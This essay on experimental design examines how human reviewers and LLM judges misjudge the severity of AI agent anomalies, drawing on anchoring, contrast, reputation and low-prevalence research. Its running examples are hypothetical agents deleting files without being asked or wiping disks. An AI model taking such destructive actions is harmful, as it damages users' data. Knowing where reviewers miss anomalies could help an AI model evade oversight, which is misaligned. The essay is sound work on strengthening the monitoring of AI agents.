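The theory needs a threshold between outputs that seem close enough to the expectation to count as the same and outputs that seem different. Sherif describes such limits for opinions in *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*. The positions a person finds acceptable form a latitude of acceptance, and those the person finds objectionable form a latitude of rejection. People can also remain noncommittal about a position. A reviewer's equivalent of the latitude of acceptance would be everything she regards as normal for this agent, which might include a deleted log file but would exclude a wiped disk.

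Strong views shift these limits. Sherif reports an experiment in which 300 college students, about a third of them Black, sorted 114 statements by how favourable they were to the social position of Black people. Students with strong views put a disproportionate number of statements into the extreme categories, especially the one furthest from their own position. They mainly displaced the neutral statements. When they could choose how many categories to use, they used only three or four. By analogy, a security engineer who firmly opposes any unrequested deletion may rate a borderline case as a serious breach, while a colleague without strong views gives it a middling score.

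The range of faults a reviewer expects may also matter. Sherif and colleagues expected assimilation to reach further when the weights in a series were more varied, but they didn't test this. If they were right, a reviewer who expects an agent's faults to range from 0 to 4 might regard a 5 as normal, while one who expects every fault to be a 1 might not.

A movable threshold makes the theory hard to refute. If reviewers overstate the severity of an output that should have seemed close to their expectation, a defender of the theory can reply that the threshold must have been lower than assumed. To rule this out, researchers have to measure the threshold before they collect severity ratings. They could adapt the method from Sherif's work on the 1956 US presidential election. He gave 406 students nine statements, ranging from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic, and asked them to mark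 the most acceptable, any others they could accept, the most objectionable, and any others they objected to.

Reviewers could sort nine outputs in the same way, into those that are normal for the agent, those that are out of character and those they can't place. These reviewers should get the same briefing as the people who will rate severity, but they shouldn't rate severity themselves, because the nine outputs could anchor their ratings.

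### What each theory predicts for three outputs

Suppose reviewers expect an agent's faults to have a severity of 1. Without that expectation, three of its outputs would score 3, 5 and 8. A simple model of the expectation's influence is

r = w × E + (1 − w) × u

where r is the rating, E the expected severity, u the rating without the expectation and w the weight of the expectation. A positive w moves the rating towards the expectation and a negative w moves it away. An ordinary weighted average, with w between 0 and 1, can therefore produce assimilation but never contrast.

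The table shows the ratings under different assumptions about w. All the numbers are invented.

| Pattern | Mild output | Middling output | Severe output | Gap between severe and mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expectation | 3.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Assimilation alone (20% pull) | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| Contrast alone (10% push) | 3.2 | 5.4 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| Assimilation that fades with distance | 2.2 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
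| Assimilation for near outputs, contrast for far ones | 2.2 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 6.7 |

In the bottom row, w is 0.4 for the mild output, 0 for the middling one and about −0.13 for the severe one. This is the only pattern in which the shift changes sign, with the mild output rated lower than in the top row and the severe one rated higher. The fading pattern understates the mild output by the same amount but leaves the severe output at 8. That pattern would fit Anderson's result, but it supports only half of the claim.

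Researchers could tell these patterns apart by showing the same three outputs to two randomly assigned groups. One group reads in its briefing that the agent's past faults had an average severity of about 1. The other gets the same briefing without that sentence. Both groups answer the same severity question on the same scale. The second group's scores serve as the benchmark severities in the top row of the table, so comparing the two groups measures the sentence's effect on the ratings.

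Each reviewer should score only one output. A reviewer who expects trivial faults will stop expecting them after reading about a wiped disk, so her later scores would reflect a different expectation. The experiment therefore needs many reviewers. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and each group has 100 reviewers per output, the chance of detecting both a drop of 0.8 points for the mild output and a rise of 0.9 for the severe one is about 72%. With 130 reviewers per output in each group, the chance is about 86%, but three outputs and two groups then require 780 people.

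The drop in ratings of the mild output and the rise in ratings of the severe output need separate tests. A wider gap between the two ratings in the group that expected trivial faults is not enough to show both, because contrast alone or fading assimilation also widens the gap without the effect changing sign between the mild and the severe output.

Before they see the results, the researchers should also use scores from a third group of people to decide which outputs count as mild or severe. If they instead sorted a large collection of outputs by the scores of the group that expected trivial faults, chance errors alone would make the lowest-scoring outputs look understated and the highest-scoring ones overstated compared with the other group's scores.

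### Looking for similarities or for differences

Distance alone doesn't explain what happens in a reviewer's mind on either side of the threshold. Strack and Mussweiler (1997) proposed the selective accessibility model in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*. When people compare an item with an anchor, they recall certain facts about the item, and these facts remain easy to recall when they judge it. People who look for similarities to the anchor remember those similarities, so their judgement moves towards it, while looking for differences moves their judgement away.

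A reviewer might hear that an agent makes trivial mistakes and then find that it has deleted a file. If she asks herself whether this is the usual kind of slip, she may notice that the file was small and that the agent reported the deletion. If she asks what is different this time, she may notice that nobody requested the deletion and that the user can't undo it. All four facts are in the record, but she would probably rate the deletion less severely after the first question than after the second. The model therefore implies that a form with the question "How does this differ from the agent's normal behaviour?" could make reviewers more severe.

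The facts must also be relevant to the judgement. In one of Strack and Mussweiler's experiments, people first decided whether the Brandenburg Gate was wider or narrower, or taller or shorter, than a given figure, and then estimated its width or height. The figure pulled estimates more strongly when both questions concerned the same dimension. Another experiment produced contrast when the two questions concerned sufficiently different objects and the facts recalled about one did not represent the other.

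Researchers disagree about how closely an anchor must match what is being estimated. Oppenheimer (2008) describes evidence that anchoring often disappears when the anchor and the estimate concern different dimensions, but also research suggesting that anchoring is more widespread. It is therefore unclear whether telling anomaly reviewers that an agent rarely fails affects their ratings of how bad its failures are.

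Brewer and Chapman (2003), in *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards*, tested whether contrast also depends on relevance. They analysed questionnaires from 291 students, who gave a percentage for either how likely each everyday hazard was to happen to them in the next year or how much they could control it. Each student first rated two or eight hazards that a pilot study had found to be extreme on the question asked, all high or all low. They then rated eight moderate hazards, such as getting the flu or spraining an ankle, which the pilot study had placed near 50% on both questions. Some students answered the same question for both sets, and others switched questions between sets.

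The extreme hazards produced contrast only when there were eight of them and the question stayed the same. In that condition, students who had started with high-rated hazards rated the first moderate one 0.69 standard deviations lower than students who had started with low-rated ones. Brewer and Chapman call this a small effect, with a correlation of 0.18. They found no significant contrast in the other seven moderate hazards, but the average for those seven differed by 0.25 in the same direction, so the effect may have weakened rather than disappeared.

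These results fit the selective accessibility model, because changing the question removed the contrast. They show less clearly how many extreme examples are needed to produce contrast, because the low-rated hazards in the sets of eight received lower ratings than those in the sets of two, which made the larger sets more extreme as well as longer. The experiment also had no anchors at a moderate distance from the hazards that followed, so it could not show a switch from assimilation to contrast. For anomaly review, it suggests that a few extreme examples at the start of a session may affect the first score much more than later scores.

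The direction of the effect did change in a study of gymnastics judging, which *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* (Kramer, Jones and Sharma, 2013) summarises. When judges believed that consecutive gymnasts came from the same country, their scores moved towards the previous gymnast's score. When they believed that the countries differed, their scores moved away from it, so a gymnast scored higher after a weak performance. A shared nationality presumably encouraged the judges to look for similarities, and a different one to look for differences.

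In the gymnastics study, the effect switched because of a label, not a larger gap between the performances. The study therefore supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't show that distance alone reverses the shift. It also suggests that when reviewers read about a deleted file straight after a wiped disk, the deletion should seem worse if both records name the same agent and milder if they name different agents. Hiding the agents' names would prevent this difference.

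Kramer and colleagues' own experiments on faces give reason to doubt that a difference in category reliably produces contrast. In the first, 34 White students rated the attractiveness of 200 faces from 1 to 10. Each rating was positively correlated with the one before, at 0.17 for White faces and 0.15 for Chinese faces. For White faces, the correlation was weaker when the previous face was of the other sex, and in a second experiment it disappeared when the previous face was of the other race. A change of category therefore reduced or removed assimilation but did not produce contrast. Because the correlations compare one rating with the next, they may also reflect the tendency Huang and colleagues found for answers to move toward the previous answer.

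The same anchor can also produce both shifts, depending on what a person is asked to judge. In Bless and Schwarz's (2010) model, context can change either the standard of comparison or a person's picture of the item itself. In an experiment on political scandals, people who had just thought about disgraced politicians rated politicians in general as less trustworthy, but rated other individual politicians as more trustworthy. The disgraced politicians were part of the general category but served as a standard of comparison for the individuals. Similarly, after an agent wipes a disk, a reviewer might judge the agent as a whole more harshly but see the next file it deletes as minor.

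### Other explanations for the same curve

An experiment could produce ratings of 2.2, 5.0 and 8.9 without assimilation followed by contrast. Some reviewers may round small faults down to nothing, which would lower the mild output's average but wouldn't explain why the severe output scores too high. If 27% of reviewers gave the mild output a 0 and the rest gave it a 3, the average would be 2.2, the same as if everyone had lowered their score by 0.8. The individual scores would distinguish the two, since rounding leaves a cluster at 0 and most other scores unchanged. The consequences also differ, because with rounding, a team that investigates anything above 0 would miss some reports altogether.

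Floor and ceiling effects arise because reviewers can't score below 0 or above 10. These limits can shrink a shift in scores but can't reverse it, so they more often hide contrast than create a false appearance of it. A reviewer who would have given a severe output a 10 without contrast can't score it higher when contrast makes it seem worse.

The limits of a rating scale can make a briefed group seem to understate small anomalies and overstate large ones if the group without the briefing disagrees more. Suppose reviewers briefed to expect trivial faults all give one output a 1 and another a 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. In the other group, a third of the reviewers see each output as 3 points milder, a third see it the same way and a third see it as 3 points worse. Because the scale cuts off opinions beyond its ends, this group's scores are 0, 1 and 4 for the mild output and 6, 9 and 10 for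 the severe one, which average 1.7 and 8.3. The briefed group's scores then seem too low for the mild output and too high for the severe one, although the briefing has changed only how much people disagree. Comparing medians, which are 1 and 9 in both groups, avoids the error in this example.

A stretched scale is harder to rule out. It probably contributed to the results of the founding experiment, because the students had to rate the anchor 6. If they had spread the six categories evenly between 55 grams and an anchor of 347 grams, the 141-gram weight's rating would have fallen from 6 to about 2.5 without the weight feeling any lighter. Range–frequency theory likewise describes raters matching the ends of the scale to the ends of the set. Stretching does not explain why an anchor of 141 grams raised ratings, since that anchor left the range unchanged.

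Brewer and Chapman offer a similar explanation for an older experiment by Marsh and Parducci, whose subject is closer to severity. Participants rated the morality of 27 kinds of behaviour mixed with 29 others. When the 29 were immoral, participants rated the 27 more favourably. Brewer and Chapman suggest that the extreme behaviours changed the meaning of the scale. If so, the participants may not have become more tolerant.

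In a severity study, people who have read a briefing might feel surer of their judgement and use more of the scale. If they placed every score a third further from 5 than they otherwise would, the three outputs would receive 2.3, 5.0 and 9.0. These scores nearly match the mixed pattern, including the sign change, even though distance from the expected severity of 1 had no effect on them.

Adding an output that would score 1 without the briefing helps to separate the two explanations. Assimilation–contrast theory predicts no shift, because the output is exactly what the reviewers expected, whereas stretching would lower its score to 0. A group that expects a severity of 5 provides a stronger test. If the theory is right, outputs that would otherwise score 4 and 6 should move towards 5, while outputs that would score 1 and 9 should move away from it. Stretching would move all four away from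 5.

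## Deciding what raters are told before they rate

A reviewer needs some background to judge how serious a file deletion is, but her screen often also shows the model's name and a score from an LLM judge, which are not facts about the file. If she sees them before she reads the record, the model's reputation and the judge's score can influence her rating. A team can choose whether to show them, but it has little control over expectations she brings from elsewhere.

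### The model's reputation

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how a model's description affects people's opinion of it. They gave each of 162 online workers in the United States one of six language models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each family had a weak, a middling and a strong model, according to public rankings. Participants first read a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them read about the model they were about to use, another third about a stronger model from the same family, and the rest about a weaker one. Someone using GPT-3.5 might therefore believe it was GPT-5.

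Participants rated the model's intelligence from 1 to 7, and its usefulness and ease of use on a combined scale from 1 to 5. They gave these ratings before using the model and again after three tasks: recreating a picture, writing to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. Before use, the average intelligence rating was 5.46 when the page overstated the model, 5.33 when it was accurate and 4.79 when it understated the model. The overstated and understated groups differed by 0.66 standard deviations. For usefulness and ease of use, the same two groups averaged 4.21 and 3.96, a gap of 0.43 standard deviations.

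The paper is inconsistent about when participants gave these first ratings. Its procedure section puts them before the description, in which case the description could not have caused the gap. Its results section puts them after it. The later timing is probably right, because chance alone would produce such a large gap in intelligence ratings between randomly assigned groups in only about one in a thousand studies.

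After the tasks, the overstated group's ratings had fallen and the understated group's had risen, but a gap remained. Nobody can overstate the strongest model in a family or understate the weakest, so two thirds of the overstated group used the weakest model and two thirds of the understated group used the strongest. If experience alone had determined the final ratings, the overstated group should have given lower ratings than the understated group. Its ratings were still higher, in line with the description it had read, which is assimilation. The size of the remaining gap is less certain, because the main text reports significance tests for the gap before use but not afterwards.

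The description had no detectable effect on the quality of participants' work. GPT-5 scored the work, and the scores rose with the true strength of the model participants used (standardised coefficient 0.44) but not significantly with the description (0.14, p = 0.28). The quality of participants' work also did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Their opinion depended more on whether the model had met their expectations, with coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 for the two scales. The finding about quality is tentative because GPT-5's scores correlated only 0.30 with human raters' scores, and that much noise can hide a real relationship.

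The description did change how people worked. On the acronym task, the overstated group sent more and shorter messages, and their submissions were closer to the model's wording. This matters when the people who rate an agent also operate it. A tester who believes she has the flagship model may give it vaguer instructions, and the agent may then make different mistakes. Reviewers who only read finished records can't affect the agent's behavior this way.

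Morabito and colleagues asked for opinions of whole models, not for the severity of single anomalies, so the experiment doesn't show whether a good reputation would raise or lower the severity rating of a deleted file. A reviewer might rate the deletion as less severe because she assumes a capable agent had a reason for it, or as more severe because she thinks such an agent should have known better. The p-values are also not corrected for the number of tests. The gap in intelligence ratings (p = 0.0009) would remain significant after any reasonable correction, but the gap in usefulness (p = 0.029) would not remain significant after even a simple correction for two tests.

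Sun, Wu and colleagues studied individual pieces of content in *Label Effects*. People trusted the same information more when its label named a human author than when it named an AI, and eye-tracking indicated that they relied heavily on the label. Trust is different from severity, and every output in anomaly review comes from an AI, but the finding makes it more plausible that a model's name could shift the rating of a single record.

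### A score already attached to the output

A score, such as the one in Petri's default viewer, is a more direct suggestion than a name, because it is on the scale the reviewer is about to use. It also belongs to the output she is rating, unlike the score of a reference example.

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described adjustment from an anchor as one of three mental shortcuts people use to judge uncertain quantities. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, recounts their best-known demonstration. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and what the percentage was. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%.

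The weighted average used earlier for expectations, r = w × E + (1 − w) × u, gives an idea of the size of this pull. Put the wheel's number in place of E, and assume that both groups would have given the same estimate u without it and that the weight w was the same for both numbers. Then

w = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) ≈ 0.36

and u is about 34%. A number that seemed to come from a game of chance therefore received more than a third of the weight.

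Tversky and Kahneman explain anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start from the number they have seen, move towards a more plausible answer, and stop too soon. Suppose a reviewer would regard any severity from 4 to 7 as defensible for the deleted file. She may stop at 7 if she works down from a judge's score of 9, or at 4 if she works up from a score of 2. Under Strack and Mussweiler's selective accessibility model, people instead recall facts that match the number. Giving the reviewer more time should help if she stops too soon, but may only produce more one-sided reasons if she is recalling the wrong facts.

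Reviewing a judge's scores resembles checking labels that an AI has suggested, a job many online workers already do. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied 2,784 people doing this. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it "according to the AI", and the participant had to decide whether that figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors.

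The first three suggestions were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no significant difference to how participants handled the remaining seven suggestions, four of which were wrong, although Beck and colleagues had expected it to affect how much people trusted them. Participants may have checked each table afresh, or arrived with opinions about AI that three tables could not change. Some may have missed the early errors and so had no reason to lose trust.

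A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The pattern held after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, though people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways that affect how they check. The finding suggests that a panel of AI enthusiasts might miss more of a judge's mistakes in an anomaly review, and that a team should find out what its reviewers think of AI before relying on them to check a judge.

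Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer. They missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy was about the same, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. A severity form that requires a written reason only when the reviewer disagrees with the judge's score would probably reduce disagreement too. Requiring a reason in every case removes this incentive to agree.

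Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for the task. A wrong severity score is more like the last kind, because the record contains no correct number to compare it with. The experiment doesn't show how far the suggestions pulled people's answers, because every participant saw a suggestion for every table.

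### Judges that have seen an earlier score

The judge's score may itself depend on an earlier score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight language models repeatedly score the quality of 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. Another also described the text as a revision, gave an attempt number and listed a prior score. The researchers drew the prior score at random from between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text.

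The average score fell for all eight judges, from a drop of 0.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the drop was statistically significant for seven of them. With an acceptance threshold of 4, Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. All eight are older models, and newer judges may react differently.

It is unclear how much of the fall was due to numerical anchoring, because every prior score was low and the prompt that included it also included the attempt number. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, describing the text as a revision lowered its average score from 5.00 to 4.80. Adding the attempt number and a prior score lowered it to 4.36, with little difference between prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9. On a summarising task, however, the same model's score rose by 0.27 points for each extra point of the prior score, as anchoring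 would predict. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test high prior scores, so their results don't show whether these would raise judges' scores.

A warning to disregard the earlier score had mixed results. It did not help GPT-4.1 on the summarising task, where the average fell by 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. In a different test, GPT-4.1 sorted 219 commercial messages into three categories. Without the warning, seeing a wrong label first reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the label. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave irrelevant earlier scores out of the prompt.

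People who review judges' scores need to know when one judge has seen another's score, because they can easily count one opinion twice. Suppose one judge gives the deleted file a 2 for severity and a second judge, which has the first score in its prompt, gives it a 3. A reviewer who sees both numbers may take them as independent support for a low rating, even though the second judge might have given a 5 without seeing the first score.

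The judge's written reasons may not show a reviewer what influenced the verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers gave judges texts labelled as coming from a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source. The labels shifted the verdicts, and the judges preferred texts labelled as human to those labelled as unknown, but their written justifications never mentioned the labels. A reviewer should therefore check what information was in the judge's prompt, which the software can record, rather than infer it from the explanation.

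### When following the score is sensible

Collins rightly objects to treating every movement towards a displayed score as an error, as this discussion has so far. The wheel in Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration had nothing to do with the United Nations, so any influence it had was unjustified. But a judge's score usually contains some information, and a reviewer who ignored it could be less accurate. Kapetanovic and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier scores can help human raters calibrate when individual ratings are noisy.

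Collins's main example is a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a course. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that an AI model was 85% accurate, although its accuracy in the main task was only about 60%. When the model was wrong, people who saw its predictions did worse than people who worked alone, which the researchers attributed to anchoring bias. But the participants had good reason to follow a model they believed to be 85% accurate. They also did better than people working alone when the model was right.

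High agreement with a machine does not prove bias either. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures for RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk reoffend. The low rate of disagreement may not reflect excessive trust, because the 18% covers only the high-risk classifications and the officials may be right to accept most of the others.

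To call a reviewer's trust excessive, a team needs to know how much weight the score deserves. If her own reading and the judge's score are both unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight on the judge's score that makes the combined rating most accurate is

w* = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_m²)

Here σ_u is the standard deviation of the rater's errors when she works alone, and σ_m is the standard deviation of the judge's errors, with both sets of errors measured against the benchmark severity. The judge's score deserves less weight as σ_m increases.

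Suppose reviewers who see no score give the deleted file a 5 on average, with σ_u = 2, and the judge's score is 9. The table shows the rating the formula would justify for judges of different accuracy, and how wrong reviewers would be if they averaged 7 in every case. The numbers are invented.

| Judge's typical error (σ_m) | Justified weight | Justified rating | Excess if reviewers enter 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
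| 1 point | 0.8 | 8.2 | −1.2 |
| 2 points | 0.5 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 points | 0.2 | 5.8 | +1.2 |
| Score drawn at random | 0 | 5.0 | +2.0 |

The same rating of 7 shows too little trust if the judge is accurate and too much if the judge is poor. An experiment with a single judge can measure how far reviewers change their ratings in response to its score, but not whether they know when they should. To test that, the researchers have to vary the accuracy of the score.

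Researchers can do so by adding random errors to the judge's scores. The software randomly raises or lowers each score by 1 point in one group and by 3 points in another. Using only outputs with original scores from 3 to 7 keeps the altered scores on the scale. The researchers should tell each group truthfully how large the errors typically are. They should also let reviewers practise on some outputs, then show them the benchmark severity of each. This avoids the misleading accuracy claim in Rastogi and colleagues' study.

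Because the errors are random, outputs with raised scores are no worse on average than outputs with lowered ones. Any difference between their ratings must come from the displayed number. If reviewers in the second group give an average of 6.2 when the score is 3 points too high and 4.4 when it is 3 points too low, the weight they place on it is

w = (6.2 − 4.4) / 6 = 0.3

Suppose the judge's own errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and the reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. Adding errors with a standard deviation of 3 points gives the displayed score an error variance of 1 + 9 = 10. The justified weight is then 4 / (4 + 10), or 0.29, so these reviewers, who give the score a weight of 0.3, trust it about as much as they should. In the group with 1-point added errors, the error variance is 1 + 1 = 2 and the justified weight is 4 / (4 + 2), or 0.67. If reviewers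 there also gave the score a weight of 0.3, they would be trusting it too little.

If ratings otherwise have a standard deviation of 2 points, 200 independent ratings in the second group are enough to estimate the weight with a standard error of about 0.05. The first group needs about nine times as many for the same precision, because the errors used to estimate the weight are only a third as large in that group.

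The formula is only a guide because it assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the reviewers' errors. An alarming phrase in the record might mislead both. In the table's row for a 4-point error, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of errors would reduce the justified weight from 0.2 to zero.

People can also give an algorithm's answer too little weight. Collins argues that they more often adjust too far from a good algorithm's answer than not far enough. He reanalysed an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people could alter a statistical model's forecasts. In one group, their changes left the average error about the same, and in another, they increased it. However, that model forecast better than people did, so a team should check whether its own judge also does better than its reviewers before encouraging them to defer to it more.

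### Hiding names and scores, and what it costs

Morabito and colleagues recommend that evaluations based on users' judgements either hide the model's identity or measure what the users expected. Hiding the name is easy if it appears only at the top of the screen. It is harder if the agent's record also contains the name in file paths or in the agent's own messages, and a reviewer who knows the models well may still recognise one from its style. Careless editing to remove these clues can also remove facts that raters need to judge severity, such as which permissions the agent had.

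Hiding the name also changes the meaning of a surprise rating. A reviewer who doesn't know which agent deleted the file can only rate how surprising the deletion is for an AI agent in general. If the team wants to know whether the deletion is unusual for this agent, they have to tell her something about its record. She can rate severity first, then read the agent's name and history, and rate surprise last. The software should lock the severity rating before it shows her the name, so that she can't go back and revise it.

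If the team can't hide the agent's name, it can ask reviewers beforehand how severe they expect the agent's faults to be, then compare the ratings of people with different expectations. This is weaker than hiding the name, because reviewers who expect severe faults may rate more harshly for other reasons. Asking for a number could also create an anchor, so it is safer to ask reviewers to answer in words.

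If the judge's score is hidden until the reviewer has entered her own, it can't influence her first rating. The effect on her final answer is less obvious. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI system. Its assessment was correct for the first two defendants and wrong for the third. Half the participants saw the assessment before giving their own judgement, and the other half judged first. Across this and a second experiment, wrong assessments reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw them before judging. Part of that difference is inevitable, because an assessment can't change a judgement someone has already given.

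Studies that Agudo and colleagues review are more informative about the final answer. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people estimated the risk that defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Those who gave an estimate before seeing an algorithm's assessment and another afterwards were the most accurate, ahead of people who saw the assessment first and people who never saw it. When Buçinca and colleagues asked people to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal, those who answered before seeing a suggestion were less likely to follow a wrong one, though they still followed some.

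Answering first can also make people too reluctant to change their minds. In a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction and were told the program was 68% accurate. They adjusted their own predictions in only a minority of cases. Agudo and colleagues suggest that this was partly because participants knew the program's error rate and partly because they had made their own predictions first. A reviewer who has already rated an output's severity as 3 may likewise resist a correct rating of 8, so rating first may work better for collecting independent scores than for finding dangerous outputs.

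The main drawback of rating first is the effort it takes. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* argues that people who only correct a machine's scores tend to approve them without much thought, but that people who grade long responses without support find it slow and disagree more. Their criteria can also shift as they work, because some only become clear after they see particular outputs. The article proposes that people decide which facts matter and a language model searches the responses for them. For the deleted file, reviewers could list facts such as whether a backup existed and whether the agent reported the deletion. The model would locate the relevant passages without scoring them. This saves reading time, but reviewers may overlook anything the model fails to find.

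Recording both ratings takes one extra entry per output. The team can use the first rating in a benchmark or a comparison between models, and the second to decide what to investigate. The two together also show how much each reviewer relies on the judge. If a reviewer enters a 5, sees the judge's 9 and changes her rating to 6, she has moved a quarter of the way toward the judge's score. The team should estimate this fraction over many outputs, because one case is weak evidence and the fraction is undefined when her first rating equals the judge's score. It should also guard against reviewers giving careless first ratings because they know they will see the judge's score, for example by telling them that the score will never be shown for a random tenth of the outputs.

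A team with too many records for this can hide the scores on a random sample. With 1,000 records, reviewers might rate 100 before seeing the judge's score and check the other 900 with the score visible. If they agree with the judge to within a point on 60% of the hidden sample and 85% of the rest, the displayed scores are increasing agreement. Benchmark severities for some records from both sets would show whether displaying the scores also increases accuracy. If the team uses corrected scores to improve the judge, it should take them from the hidden sample, because corrections made with the score visible could reinforce the judge's mistakes.

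## Rating outputs when anomalies are rare

Even if a team hides the model's name and the judge's score, a reviewer learns from her queue how often something goes wrong. If 98 of the last 100 records were harmless, she may skim the next one and overlook a deleted file. Or she may start flagging minor problems that she ignored when agents were wiping disks every week. Psychologists have observed both reactions, and which one occurs seems to depend largely on whether people find out if their answers were right.

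In most of the experiments, participants made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a bag contained a weapon or whether a dot was blue. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about whether a reviewer will flag a record as anomalous than about the severity score she gives it afterwards.

### Missing rare targets

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained a target and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in searches for letters, road hazards and skin lesions.

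Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so that cancer stayed rare in the radiologists' daily practice. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily work than in this session. The mammograms were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the difference, though a special session may differ from a working day in other ways.

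Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for such misses. A reviewer may have become worse at telling anomalous records from ordinary ones, or she may want more evidence before she flags anything. If H is the share of anomalous records she flags and F the share of ordinary records she flags by mistake, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The sensitivity d′ measures how well she tells the records apart, and the criterion c how strict she is. Suppose she flags 80% of anomalous records and 20% of ordinary ones, and a month later 60% and 8%. Her d′ is about 1.7 both times, but c has risen from 0 to about 0.6. She can still recognise an anomaly as well as before, and is simply more reluctant to report one.

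Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. People were less willing to report a target when targets were rare, by 1.80 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity did not reliably change. The direction of this shift is hardly in doubt, but its size may be overstated because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

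Misses may come from inattention or from ending a search early, as well as from a stricter criterion. People give up a search sooner when they seldom find anything, which could matter a great deal when the deletion is near the end of a long agent record. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to inattention. If they are right, shorter review sessions may help more than asking reviewers to be less strict.

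### Widening the definition

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a shift in the other direction. In the first of their seven experiments, 21 students judged 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, one at a time as blue or not blue. Half the dots came from the blue end throughout for one group, while for the other that share fell in steps after the 200th dot, reaching 6% from the 351st. By the end, the second group were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's answers hardly changed.

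The shift was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, and when the share dropped abruptly instead of gradually. When blue dots became more common, the students' idea of blue narrowed. In another experiment, the researchers asked some students to judge each colour consistently, and gave others the same instruction plus the promise of a $10 bonus for the five most consistent people. Both groups still widened their idea of blue. The bonus may have helped a little. The coefficient measuring the difference from students with a stable share of blue dots was 22.0 with neither the instruction nor the bonus, 27.8 with the instruction alone, and 15.3 with both.

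The same thing happened when 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to count more neutral ones as threats.

The last experiment is the closest to anomaly review. In it, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Other people had already rated each proposal on a seven-point scale, which gave the researchers a benchmark. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant as a remedy for itching when it would actually cause itching. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students became more likely to reject ambiguous ones. Like anomaly reviewers, the students read a text and judged whether the conduct in it was acceptable. But they chose between "approve" and "reject", so the experiment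 doesn't show whether they would also have given an ambiguous proposal a higher severity score.

### Feedback and the direction of the shift

Participants in many search experiments are told whether their answers are right, but those in Levari and colleagues' study were not. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether this difference explains the conflict. They analysed answers from 51 online workers, each of whom judged two series of 600 dots, one with feedback after every answer and one without. In both series, the share of blue dots dropped without warning from 50% to 10% after the 200th dot. Once blue was rare, people called fewer dots blue when they received feedback and more dots blue when they did not.

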